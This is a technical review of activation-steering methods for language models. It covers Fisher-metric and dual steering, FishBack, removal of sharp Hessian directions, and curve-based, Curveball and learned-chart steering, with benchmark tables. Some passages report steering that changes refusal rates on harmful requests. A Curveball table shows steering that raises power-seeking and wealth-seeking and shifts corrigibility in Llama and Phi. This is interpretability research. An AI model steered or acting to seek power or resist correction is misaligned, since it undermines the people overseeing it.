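Equal steps along the two coordinates raise the score equally, but the squared Fisher length is 100 times larger for a step along the first. Half the squared Fisher length of the Euclidean step (0.5, 0.5) is 12.6. The smallest value that gives the same increase in score is 0.495, for a step of about (0.01, 0.99), so the value for the Euclidean step is about 25 times larger.

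No other probe would make the difference larger with this metric. Wang and colleagues prove that if the eigenvalues of $G$ lie between $a$ and $b$, the squared Fisher length of the Euclidean step is at most $(a+b)^2/(4ab)$ times that of the best step, a factor of 25.5 here. With $q = (1, 0)$ the two steps are the same, because only the coordinate with the larger eigenvalue affects the score. The difference is therefore large only when the eigenvalues are far apart and the probe combines directions with small and large eigenvalues.

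A step's cosine similarity to the best step is a poor guide to the KL divergence it causes. In the example, the Euclidean step has a cosine of 0.71 with the best one. Suppose there is also a third coordinate that does not affect the score and whose entry in $G$ is only 0.0001. Adding a movement of 1 along this coordinate to the best step gives a step with a cosine of 0.70 to the original, but increases the estimated KL divergence by only 0.00005.

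In real networks $G$ often has eigenvalues at or near zero, and dividing by them gives enormous steps. Researchers therefore replace $G$ with $G + \mu I$, where $\mu > 0$ is called the damping. Heavy damping brings the step closer to the Euclidean one, which raises the cost. In the two-coordinate example, the cost rises only to 0.50 with $\mu = 1$, but to 5.8 with $\mu = 100$.

Damping also makes the step depend somewhat on the choice of coordinates again, since $\mu I$ is a multiple of the Euclidean metric. Picozzi rewrote one model's activations in other coordinates and compared the resulting steps. When the damping term was transformed along with $G$, the step stayed the same up to rounding error. Using the identity matrix in the new coordinates instead gave a median relative error of 1.23.

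### Dual steering at the last layer

Park and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same rule for the last layer in another way. They describe each final activation by two sets of coordinates. The primal coordinates are the activation $\lambda$ itself. The dual coordinates are the average unembedding vector, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities:

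$$\phi(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma_y.$$

If the only tokens are "yes" and "no", with scores $x$ and 0, the primal coordinate is $x$ and the dual coordinate is the probability of "yes".

The two sets of coordinates give different midpoints between two predictions. Suppose one activation gives "Paris" 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20%, and another gives "Berlin" 79%, "Paris" 1% and "the" 20%. Averaging the primal coordinates averages the scores, which favours tokens that are fairly likely under both predictions. "The" rises to 53%, and each city gets 24%. Averaging the dual coordinates gives the mixture of the two predictions, with 40% for each city and 20% for "the". A real model may not be able to produce the exact mixture, in which case the result is the closest prediction it can make.

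Park and colleagues observed the same contrast in MetaCLIP-2, a Meta model that matches images with captions. An image of a black-and-white dog was much more likely at the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in primal coordinates than at either end. At the midpoint in dual coordinates, the probability was spread over the images that suited either caption.

Dual steering adds the probe's weights $\beta$ to the dual coordinates instead of the primal ones:

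$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta.$$

A small step $\Delta$ in $\lambda$ changes $\phi$ by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix at the last layer. The step that adds $t\beta$ to $\phi$ is therefore $tH^{-1}\beta$, the same step that the formula above gives as the shortest under the Fisher metric.

The result also holds for large changes, where the quadratic approximation fails. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches the activation whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction, among all activations with a chosen probe score, if such an activation exists.

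A second part of their theorem concerns off-target change and needs a stronger assumption. Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" 40%, "mother" 10%, "uncle" 16%, "aunt" 4% and "friend" 30%. The female word has a fifth of the combined probability in both the "father"/"mother" pair and the "uncle"/"aunt" pair. An ideal intervention that raises this share to four fifths would give "father" 10%, "mother" 40%, "uncle" 4% and "aunt" 16%, and leave "friend" at 30%. The first pair would still total 50% and the second 20%.

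If every prediction under consideration factorises in this way, the total divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{concept}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{off-target}}.$$

Here $m$ is the combined starting probability of the paired words, 70% in the example. The probe score fixes the female share, so the first part is the same for every candidate. Minimising the total therefore also minimises the off-target part. In the reversed KL divergence, $m$ is instead the paired words' probability after the step, so moving probability from the pairs to "friend" can lower the total. Park and colleagues link this to the leakage they observe with Euclidean steering.

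The assumption requires all pairs to have the same odds. It fails for a prompt about a monarch if "king" is 20 times as likely as "queen" while "uncle" and "aunt" are equally likely. Park and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in practice, but argue that the two methods move probability differently even then.

They also assume that a given probe score always means the same probability for the concept. In their experiments, however, activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than activations from ordinary text with the same probe score.

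This is a natural risk of choosing the step that changes the output least for a given rise in the probe's score. Suppose a third coordinate has no effect on the output, but the probe mistakenly gives it a small weight, so $q = (1, 1, 0.1)$ and $G$ has the diagonal entries 100, 1 and 0. With damping of 0.01, half of the rise in the probe's score comes from the third coordinate. The step changes the output so little partly because it moves along a coordinate that affects the probe but not the model. Using the log-odds of two possible next tokens as the target avoids this, because a step that leaves the output unchanged also leaves the log-odds unchanged.

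### Running dual steering on real models

Dual coordinates are bounded. For "yes" and "no", the dual coordinate is a probability, so adding to it eventually gives a number above 1, which no activation can produce. Park and colleagues therefore take many short steps. At each step, they compute the Fisher matrix, add damping, solve for the direction and move a fixed distance.

The damping also helps when a model is too certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the Fisher matrix contains almost no information about the difference between "father" and "mother". The damped steps first make the prediction less certain, which gives the female words enough probability for the method to work.

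Park and colleagues ran their tests on MetaCLIP-2 and Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model. For Gemma, they took passages from a large collection of web text and either changed verbs to the third person, the -ing form or the past tense, or changed English words to French. For MetaCLIP-2, they changed colours, shapes or objects in photographs and computer-generated images. Their probes were differences between averages, in either primal or dual coordinates.

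One passage ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering towards the third person should replace "maintain" with "maintains". Euclidean steering eventually did this, but at intermediate steps it gave a lot of probability to the word "to". Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In a similar test with the caption "a photo of one cat", when Euclidean steering moved towards "dog", the top result at intermediate steps was a picture of a cat with a dog.

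In their tests, Park and colleagues measured the total probability of the paired tokens, the divergence of the off-target distribution and changes in its ranking. Both methods could raise the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering generally did better on all three measures.

Euclidean steering worked well when the total probability of the pairs stayed about the same. This can happen when nearly all the probability starts on paired tokens, so little can move to other tokens. It was also common when the added vector was the usual steering vector, a difference between average primal activations. Even then, the ranking of the off-target options could change considerably.

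### Moving the metric to earlier layers

Most steering happens well before the last layer. A probe $\beta$ on the final activation corresponds to the weights $q = J^\top\beta$ at an earlier layer, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the layers in between. FishBack, a method from Wang and colleagues, combines these weights with the pullback metric.

They first measured how uneven the metric is. One summary is the effective rank,

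$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th eigenvalue in the total. It equals the number of dimensions if all eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 if one dominates. The example with entries of 100 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.06.

For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6, 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11, or between 2% and 17% of the dimensions. The largest eigenvalue was about 50 to 95 million times the smallest. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, but Wang and colleagues computed it from only the 50 or so leading directions, so the full spectrum could give a higher figure.

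An effective rank this low allows large reductions in off-target KL divergence, but whether they occur depends on the probe. Wang and colleagues tested three verb changes, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability, and compared methods only where both had reached the same target. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so a ratio above 1 means FishBack had less off-target effect. For the two larger models, the table covers early and middle layers.

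| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between one pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Same procedure, Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Results varied widely around these medians. The ordinary difference between averages beat FishBack in about 30% of cases on each model. If someone could choose the best of the five existing methods for each case, FishBack's advantage would shrink to 1.25 on GPT-2 Small, 1.64 on Llama and 1.49 on Qwen.

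The last row of the table is the most informative because its two runs use the same probe, step-by-step procedure and targets, and differ only in the correction from the metric. On GPT-2 Small, most of FishBack's advantage over the method based on one pair of prompts must therefore come from something other than that correction, such as a better choice of target or the repeated recalculation.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the metric has to match the layer by omitting the Jacobian. When they used the last layer's Fisher matrix at earlier layers without converting it, off-target divergence on GPT-2 Small and Qwen was 1.35 to 3.56 times as high as with the pullback metric. On the two larger models, the unconverted matrix gave nearly the same direction as the Euclidean step, with a cosine of about 0.95 between them in early and middle layers.

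### Where FishBack stops helping

At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen remained statistically significant. In GPT-2 Small, however, all 18 comparisons at layer 11 were significant.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of FishBack's advantage to a more even metric, which leaves less to correct. This explanation fits Qwen, where the ratio between the metric's largest and smallest eigenvalues fell from about 120,000 at layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. It fits Llama less well, because the ratio was almost the same at layer 16, where FishBack still had an advantage, as at layer 24, where it did not.

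Another possible cause is that FishBack does not take exactly the step that is shortest under the Fisher metric. That step can be nearly perpendicular to $q$, and it then needs a very large Euclidean length to change the score. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the step's perpendicular part but fix its size relative to the part along $q$, so that the final direction always has a cosine of 0.3 with $q$ on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models.

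Fixing the cosine with $q$ at 0.5 can overcorrect. In the two-coordinate example, the smallest step under the Fisher metric has a cosine of 0.71 with $q$. Forcing the cosine down to 0.5 raises the step's size under that metric from 0.495 to 7.6, and forcing it to 0.3 raises it to 62, well above the Euclidean step's 12.6. The uncorrected directions had median cosines of 0.82 and 0.87 with $q$ at the deepest layers of Llama and Qwen, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 at the earliest ones. A fixed cosine of 0.5 therefore overshoots most at the deepest layers, where the advantage vanished. Testing the exact step at those layers would show whether overcorrection explains the loss.

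The measure of off-target change is also incomplete. It compares only the tokens outside the verb pairs, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If steering moved probability away from the verbs and raised every other token's probability by the same factor, the measure would be zero. Wang and colleagues argue that it captures most of the off-target change when the concept's tokens have little probability, but they chose contexts in which those tokens had at least 70% of the probability.

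All three concepts are also verb forms with neat pairs of tokens. Wang and colleagues reply that testing more concepts would not affect their result, because under the quadratic approximation the Euclidean step never disturbs the model's output less than the Fisher step does for the same change in any concept. They are right about the theorem, but it does not establish how much the Fisher step would reduce the disturbance for politeness or honesty, or whether the approximation would hold for the steps needed to change them.

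### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi tested a wider range of objectives, including true answers about capital cities, less sycophancy and writing style. The main experiment was also a sharper test of the theory, because it predicted how much each correction would save before making any intervention. With $u = (G+\mu I)^{-1}q$, the predicted ratio of Euclidean to Fisher cost is

$$R = \frac{q^\top G q}{(q^\top q)^2}\bigg/\frac{u^\top G u}{(q^\top u)^2}.$$

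Each fraction is a step's cost per squared unit of effect. With no damping, the two-coordinate example gives $R = 25.5$.

Picozzi obtained 3,515 usable measurements of the actual ratio across 11 models from six families, at three depths. The median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.967, and predicted savings were almost proportional to real ones. The theory guarantees such agreement only for very small steps, so Picozzi tried three step sizes. The average ratio of measured to predicted savings fell from 0.918 at the smallest step size to 0.860 at the middle one and 0.755 at the largest.

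One remedy is to recompute the direction after every short step. With this approach, the Euclidean method accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher method for the same effect. These factors are far higher than Wang and colleagues', but the effects were also much smaller. The largest effect raised the log-odds of the preferred answer by 0.4, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 60%, whereas FishBack's targets went up to 90%.

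Picozzi also built vectors for use on many prompts. Four "donor" prompts supplied the direction of the wanted change, and Picozzi used the metric, averaged over four reference prompts, to limit side effects. Picozzi then added the same vector to the activations of eight new prompts. In all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, the average change across the new prompts was in the intended direction.

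When both vectors had the same effect on the donor prompts, the Fisher vector caused about a third to a sixth as much divergence over whole reference texts as the Euclidean vector. Those texts continued the four prompts that Picozzi had used to build the metric. The experiment therefore tested the intended effect on new prompts, but tested protection against divergence only on prompts that the metric already covered.

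In two chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, Picozzi computed a direction for each prompt and reported even larger reductions in off-target divergence. It was 8 to 74 times lower for reducing sycophancy and 4 to 550 times lower for writing style. These results make it less likely that the benefit is limited to verb forms, but a new user can predict little from a range as wide as 4 to 550.

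### Removing the sensitive part of a steering vector

A cheaper approach keeps an existing steering vector and removes only its most disruptive part. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, choose a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then compute the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L = -\log P(\text{token})$ with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. At a steering strength of 1, this matrix is

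$$\nabla^2_v L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[G(x) + R(x)\big].$$

The first term is the average pullback Fisher metric at the steered activations. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers and depends on the chosen token. Azizi and colleagues say that the first usually dominates. If so, the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which they call "sharp", are roughly those in which a step changes the output most. They call the directions with the smallest eigenvalues "flat".

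Their correction subtracts the steering vector's component along the 15 sharpest directions. In the two-coordinate example, this would delete the first coordinate and leave (0, 1) after rescaling, with a penalty of 0.500, compared with 0.495 for the exact optimum. Deleting a few directions can achieve most of the possible reduction if their penalties are much larger than the rest. The correction would fail if the wanted behaviour depended on the deleted directions.

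Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. The largest eigenvalue they estimated was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The sharp component made up only 1–5% of a steering vector's squared length, so removing it barely changed the vector's direction. Yet when the models wrote longer answers, the vector without this component scored better than the original in all 25 conditions. On one layer of Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

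Removing the sharp component also fixed vectors that had the opposite of their intended effect. A vector meant to make Qwen refuse harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. The corrected vector raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the original vector was less effective. At one layer, it produced a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the corrected vector.

Unlike FishBack's comparisons, these did not hold the effect on the target behaviour constant. On Llama, the cleaned vector caused a quarter to a third as much KL divergence from the unsteered model as the original vector did. Some of the improvement may come from disturbing the model less overall, which scaling down the original vector might also achieve.

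Azizi and colleagues make the stronger claim that steering along the sharp directions reverses the intended behaviour. Across all 36 conditions, the sharp component left the unwanted token more likely than the wanted one for 53–100% of inputs. But random directions did the same for 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so many of these results are hard to distinguish from the effect of a random direction. The values near 100% do suggest a consistent reversal, which does not fit well with the explanation that sharp directions act as noise.

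The 15 sharpest directions barely overlapped with the 15 directions in which activations varied most, about as much as two random sets would. Whitening, which rescales activations by how much they vary, therefore can't replace measuring their effect on the output.

### What the correction costs

Steering with an ordinary vector takes one addition per token. Dual steering takes a moderate amount of computation, because it uses only the final activation and the unembedding matrix, without rerunning the model's layers. Park and colleagues reduce the computation further by using only the 20,000 most likely of about 262,000 tokens and solving for each direction approximately.

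FishBack has to differentiate through the layers after the intervention. On the larger models, Wang and colleagues avoid building the full matrix, but the first calculation still takes the equivalent of about 280 partial passes through the model, and each of the 30 steering steps adds roughly two passes. All this computation steers only one prediction, so repeating it for every token of a long answer would be impractical for most uses.

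The two approaches that compute a reusable vector are more practical. Azizi and colleagues compute their cleaned vector in less than two minutes per layer on one GPU, and using it takes no more compute than using the original. Picozzi's averaged metric also requires the heavy computation only once. But neither vector adapts to the prompt.

### Is low off-target change the right goal?

For a narrow correction, low off-target KL divergence is close to what a user wants. Someone who changes a verb's tense, for example, wants the rest of the sentence to stay the same. The same is true of Picozzi's edits of single facts in GPT-2, where the Fisher edit caused about a tenth as much divergence in the other tokens as the Euclidean edit did for the same shift towards the new answer.

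Off-target effects are harder to define for broader changes. A model that switches to French should change nearly every later word, and one that refuses a request should write a completely different answer. Word pairs such as "run" and "runs" do not cover these cases. A method that preserves the original predictions could work against the user, for instance by changing the first word of a reply but leaving the model likely to continue as before.

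KL divergence does not account for what tokens mean, so it does not distinguish a harmless change of wording from a false statement of the same probability. When Picozzi used the same correction in fine-tuning, the model's predictions on held-out prompts changed less, but separate tests did not show that the correction better preserved the model's abilities.

The metric also cannot determine which behaviour should change, as Picozzi notes. That choice has to come from a probe, a preference or some other judgement. If the probe is bad, the intervention will be bad too, even if it is the smallest change under the metric that satisfies the probe.

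Scoring whole answers is closer to what users care about, but it introduces its own errors. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, the unsteered Mistral model's refusal rate was 12% when measured by keyword matching and 52% when judged by a language model.

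## Steering along a curve fitted to activations

We can use the Fisher metric to choose a short step, but changing a model's answer from Monday to Thursday takes a long one, and many paths connect the activations for those two days. In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the straight line with a path that follows the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. They also argued that distance along such a path nearly matches distance between the model's outputs.

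### From averages to a path

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks: adding days to a weekday, months to a month, letters to a letter and years to an age. Wurgaft and colleagues read the layer 28 activation (of 32 layers) at the last token of each prompt. The path follows the spline they used to measure distance, a function $s(u)$ that maps a position $u$ along the curve to an activation. The spline runs through the average activation for each correct answer within the first 64 principal components.

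To steer, they moved $u$ from the starting value to the target through 50 evenly spaced points. At each point, they replaced the 64 components with $s(u)$ while the model processed a prompt, then let the later layers compute a new output.

Ordinary steering mixes the two average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$, while steering along the curve mixes their positions $u_0$ and $u_1$:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

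Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between non-adjacent values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some lines, unrelated tokens had more total probability than any single value of the concept.

The extra dimensions through which the curve bends are a likely cause of these jumps, since a flat circle would not produce them. Assume the later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's point on the weekday circle. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, each score is the average of its values at the two ends. Monday and Thursday score 0.05, while Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20, so the days in between are still slightly ahead. If we add the ripple coordinates $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ at the same size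 as the main circle and rescale the vectors to length 1, the halfway scores become 0.43 for Monday and Thursday and −0.18 for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the answer jumps from Monday to Thursday.

### How far each path strays from natural outputs

To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time to outputs. They described each output by the probabilities of the concept's values plus one entry, "other", for all remaining tokens. They averaged these distributions for each correct answer, took square roots and drew a spline through the results. The square roots turn the Hellinger distance,

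$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\|,$$

into an ordinary straight-line distance. For small changes it equals the Fisher length divided by $\sqrt 8$.

The departure of an output $p$ from this curve is $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, where $q$ is the nearest point on the curve. The table gives the total departure over the 50 points of a path, and the correlation between activation distances and distances along the output curve.

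| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, activation distance along the chord | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Correlation, activation distance along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Total departure, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Total departure, curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |

The departure was on average 2.8 times lower on the curve. For scale, an even split between two days is 0.35 away from certainty about either one. The weekday total for straight lines equals fewer than three departures of that size across 50 outputs, which is consistent with a sudden jump with fairly natural outputs on both sides. Both methods do worse on ages, where the average output departs by 0.10 even on the curve.

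The correlation of 0.999 for letters and ages is weak evidence that the two curves space the values similarly. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the values, so distances on both curves grow with the number of steps between two values. The correlation over 91 ages would still exceed 0.999 if the steps on one curve alternated between lengths 1 and 3 while those on the other were all equal. The correlation of 0.89 for months shows that the spacing can differ noticeably.

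The low correlations for chords also need careful interpretation, because they compare a chord in activation space with an arc in output space. Direct Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so if a model is nearly certain of its answers, the direct distance between its outputs for ages 20 and 30 is almost the same as for ages 20 and 90. The chord may be adequate for a researcher who wants to know how different two outputs are rather than how many ages lie between them.

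The two steering methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in the shape of the path. Steering along the curve replaced only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while ordinary steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages. This could account for some of the 2.8-fold difference. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a cleaner control.

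### Grids, cylinders and a video model

The same approach works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama random walks of 2,048 words across it. The model learned from these walks which words were neighbours. The researchers then fitted a surface to the average activations for the squares. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Moving along one coordinate of the grid's surface changed the row and barely changed the column, or the reverse, whereas moving in a straight line again produced jumps.

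In Llama 3.1 70B, they also grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a stack of circles. Moving around one circle took the answer through the days in order, and the outputs were more spread out on the circles for larger numbers.

The video test used a small network trained to predict the next frame of a car climbing out of a valley. Its activations for the car's position form a curve that almost closes, because they are similar when the car is at the wall at one end and at the goal at the other. Straight-line distance is therefore a nearly useless measure, with a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.99 for distance along the curve. However, Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "output" here from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so a close match between the two curves was almost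 guaranteed. The predicted frames are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line made it blur and then jump.

### Three metrics for three kinds of steering

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each kind of steering as a shortest path under its own metric:

$$G_{\text{flat}} = I, \qquad G_{\text{density}}(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho(h)+\beta}\,I, \qquad G_{\text{pullback}}(h) = J^\top g\,J + \epsilon I.$$

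The flat metric gives straight lines. In the density-based metric, $\rho(h)$ is large where the model's activations are common and close to zero where they are rare, so the same step is longer where activations are rare. In the pullback metric, $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the output and $g$ measures distance along the curve of natural outputs. The small term $\epsilon I$ gives a nonzero length to steps that do not affect the output.

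Under the density-based metric, the shortest path follows the curve only for some values of the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\rho$ is 1 on a weekday circle of radius 1 and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, then steps on the circle keep their ordinary length and steps off it are $1/\sqrt\beta$ times as long. The arc between two opposite points has length 3.14. The straight line between them has length 20 when $\beta = 0.01$, so the shortest path follows the circle, but it has length 2.83 when $\beta = 0.5$, so the shortest path cuts across.

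Wurgaft and colleagues did not estimate $\rho$ for Llama. In their experiments they used the spline in place of the density-based metric. This is a sensible shortcut in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the two methods can give different lengths. Length along the spline weights every stretch of the curve equally, while the density-based metric would lengthen any stretch where activations are scarce.

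### Do activation paths and output paths coincide?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that the density-based and pullback metrics lead to approximately the same paths, because activations and outputs reflect one underlying geometry. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and used no information about the activation curve.

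The optimised paths bent towards that curve. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every point of the path lay on the curve. For weekdays, the optimised path had an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, and 0.78 and 0.23 for letters. This is evidence of a link, because the search could have found another route to the same outputs.

Ages fit less well, with 0.47 against 0.24. One reason could be that the search could change only 32 of the 64 components, while a curve through 91 ages may need more. The $R^2$ covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so an optimised path could deviate in any other direction without lowering it.

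The choice of layer also makes agreement more likely. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, and the activation at the last token is already close to an answer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. Agreement at a late layer doesn't show whether the curve matters earlier in the network. *Spokes, not a Ring* has since steered along a weekday spline at layers 2 to 28.

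A more basic limit is that this pullback combines all tokens outside the concept into a single entry, unlike the pullback Fisher metric over the whole vocabulary. A step that only moves probability from "the" to "purple" therefore has no length, apart from the small $\epsilon$ term. For weekdays, the eight entries must add up to 1, so at most seven independent directions can change them in any one prompt. FishBack counts changes among all the other tokens because it is designed to limit them.

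The target path must also stay on the curve of natural outputs. Without this requirement, the shortest path could jump directly from one day to another, which steering along the curve avoids. Suppose Llama always gives the right day a probability of 80% and each neighbouring day 10%. The Fisher–Rao distance between the outputs for Monday and Tuesday is then 1.94, so a route from Monday to Thursday through the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday is at least 5.8 long. The outputs for Monday and Thursday have no day in common, so they are 3.14 apart, the largest distance possible. The direct route is therefore much shorter, and its midpoint gives Monday and Thursday 40% each.

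The same thing happens in the video model. When Wurgaft and colleagues let the target take the shortest path between two outputs, without restricting it to natural outputs, the activation path left the activation curve. The path returned to the curve as they penalized unnatural outputs more heavily.

The experiments thus support the narrower claim that, at a late layer, activations that make the model pass through its usual answers in order lie fairly close to the curve of its usual activations. They do not show that the shortest path under an ordinary pullback Fisher metric follows that curve, and the worked example suggests that it often will not.

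### Curveball steering

Refusal, ambition and humour do not come in seven known values, and a researcher may have only examples with and without the trait. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, developed a method that needs just these two groups. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components after adding products of coordinates to each activation. For two coordinates and degree 2, the kernel

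$$(x\cdot y + 1)^2$$

is the ordinary dot product of two longer vectors of the form $(1, \sqrt2 x_1, \sqrt2 x_2, x_1^2, x_2^2, \sqrt2 x_1x_2)$. The kernel gives these dot products without anyone having to write out the longer vectors, which would be enormous for a real activation.

For each new token, the method maps the current activation into the kernel components, adds a multiple of the difference between the two groups' averages, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of the original activation that the mapping lost. A straight step in the kernel components becomes a step in activation space whose direction and length depend on the starting point.

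Converting a longer vector back to an activation can only be approximate, because some longer vectors don't correspond to any activation. For example, if the longer vector for a number $x$ is $(x, x^2)$, the point halfway between the vectors for −1 and 1 is (0, 1). No number maps to that point, since the square of 0 is 0. Raval and colleagues therefore reconstruct the activation from a weighted combination of training examples.

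They tested two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, the table gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour on a two-choice question. For four styles, it gives the rise in a score out of 100 assigned by a language model. "Corrigibility" is willingness to accept correction.

| | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
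|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one. It did best on the two-way questions, but on Llama it lost on three of the four styles, including rudeness by a wide margin. The linear vector barely moved Phi's choices, so the 93.4 for corrigibility may partly reflect a weak baseline. The table shows how far each method can push a trait, but not what else changes in the output.

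Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In artificial data on spheres, their method stayed up to three times closer to the data than linear steering when the spheres were strongly curved, and the two methods performed alike when the curvature was slight. Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker. They trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the length of the shortest path, measured in activation space, by the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's latent coordinates. A ratio above 1 does not establish curvature, because the scale of the latent coordinates is arbitrary. For example, a flat decoder that doubles every latent coordinate gives a ratio of 2.

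A more useful clue is whether Curveball steps are longer for training examples whose counterparts in the other group are further away, as they ideally should be. The rank correlation between step length and this distance was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where the method clearly beat linear steering on Llama. For the other five traits it was 0.14 or lower, and Curveball steering lost on four of them. Raval and colleagues suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method. Eight traits is a small sample, but the check takes little work compared with the method itself, which needs thousands of examples for each trait and extra computation at every token.

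### A learned chart

A map of the Earth is a chart, a set of flat coordinates for a curved surface. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, trained a network, the encoder, to draw a chart of activation space. It turns each activation into a point with one coordinate per value of the concept, so seven for weekdays. Training pushes the ordinary distance between two such points towards the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. If $J_\varphi$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the metric on activations is

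$$G_\varphi = J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi + \epsilon I.$$

This substitute for the pullback metric requires less computation, because a derivative of the encoder takes about a thousandth as much as one through Llama's last layers. To find a path, Oozeer and colleagues start from the straight line and adjust the points along it to minimize the path's length under $G_\varphi$.

They repeated the four tasks on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Here they averaged the departure from natural outputs over the path. The in-between values are those that should appear along the way, such as Tuesday and Wednesday when steering from Monday to Thursday.

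| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Departure, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Departure, learned chart | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target's probability at the end, line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Target's probability at the end, learned chart | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| In-between values reached, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
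| In-between values reached, learned chart | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned chart gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months and less natural ones for letters and ages. It always put the most probability on the target. But the final probability depends only on the activation at the end of the path, so a straight line to the same end point would have done equally well. The learned chart's path ended on the target's full average activation because it replaced all 4,096 coordinates, while the line and the spline replaced only 64 components.

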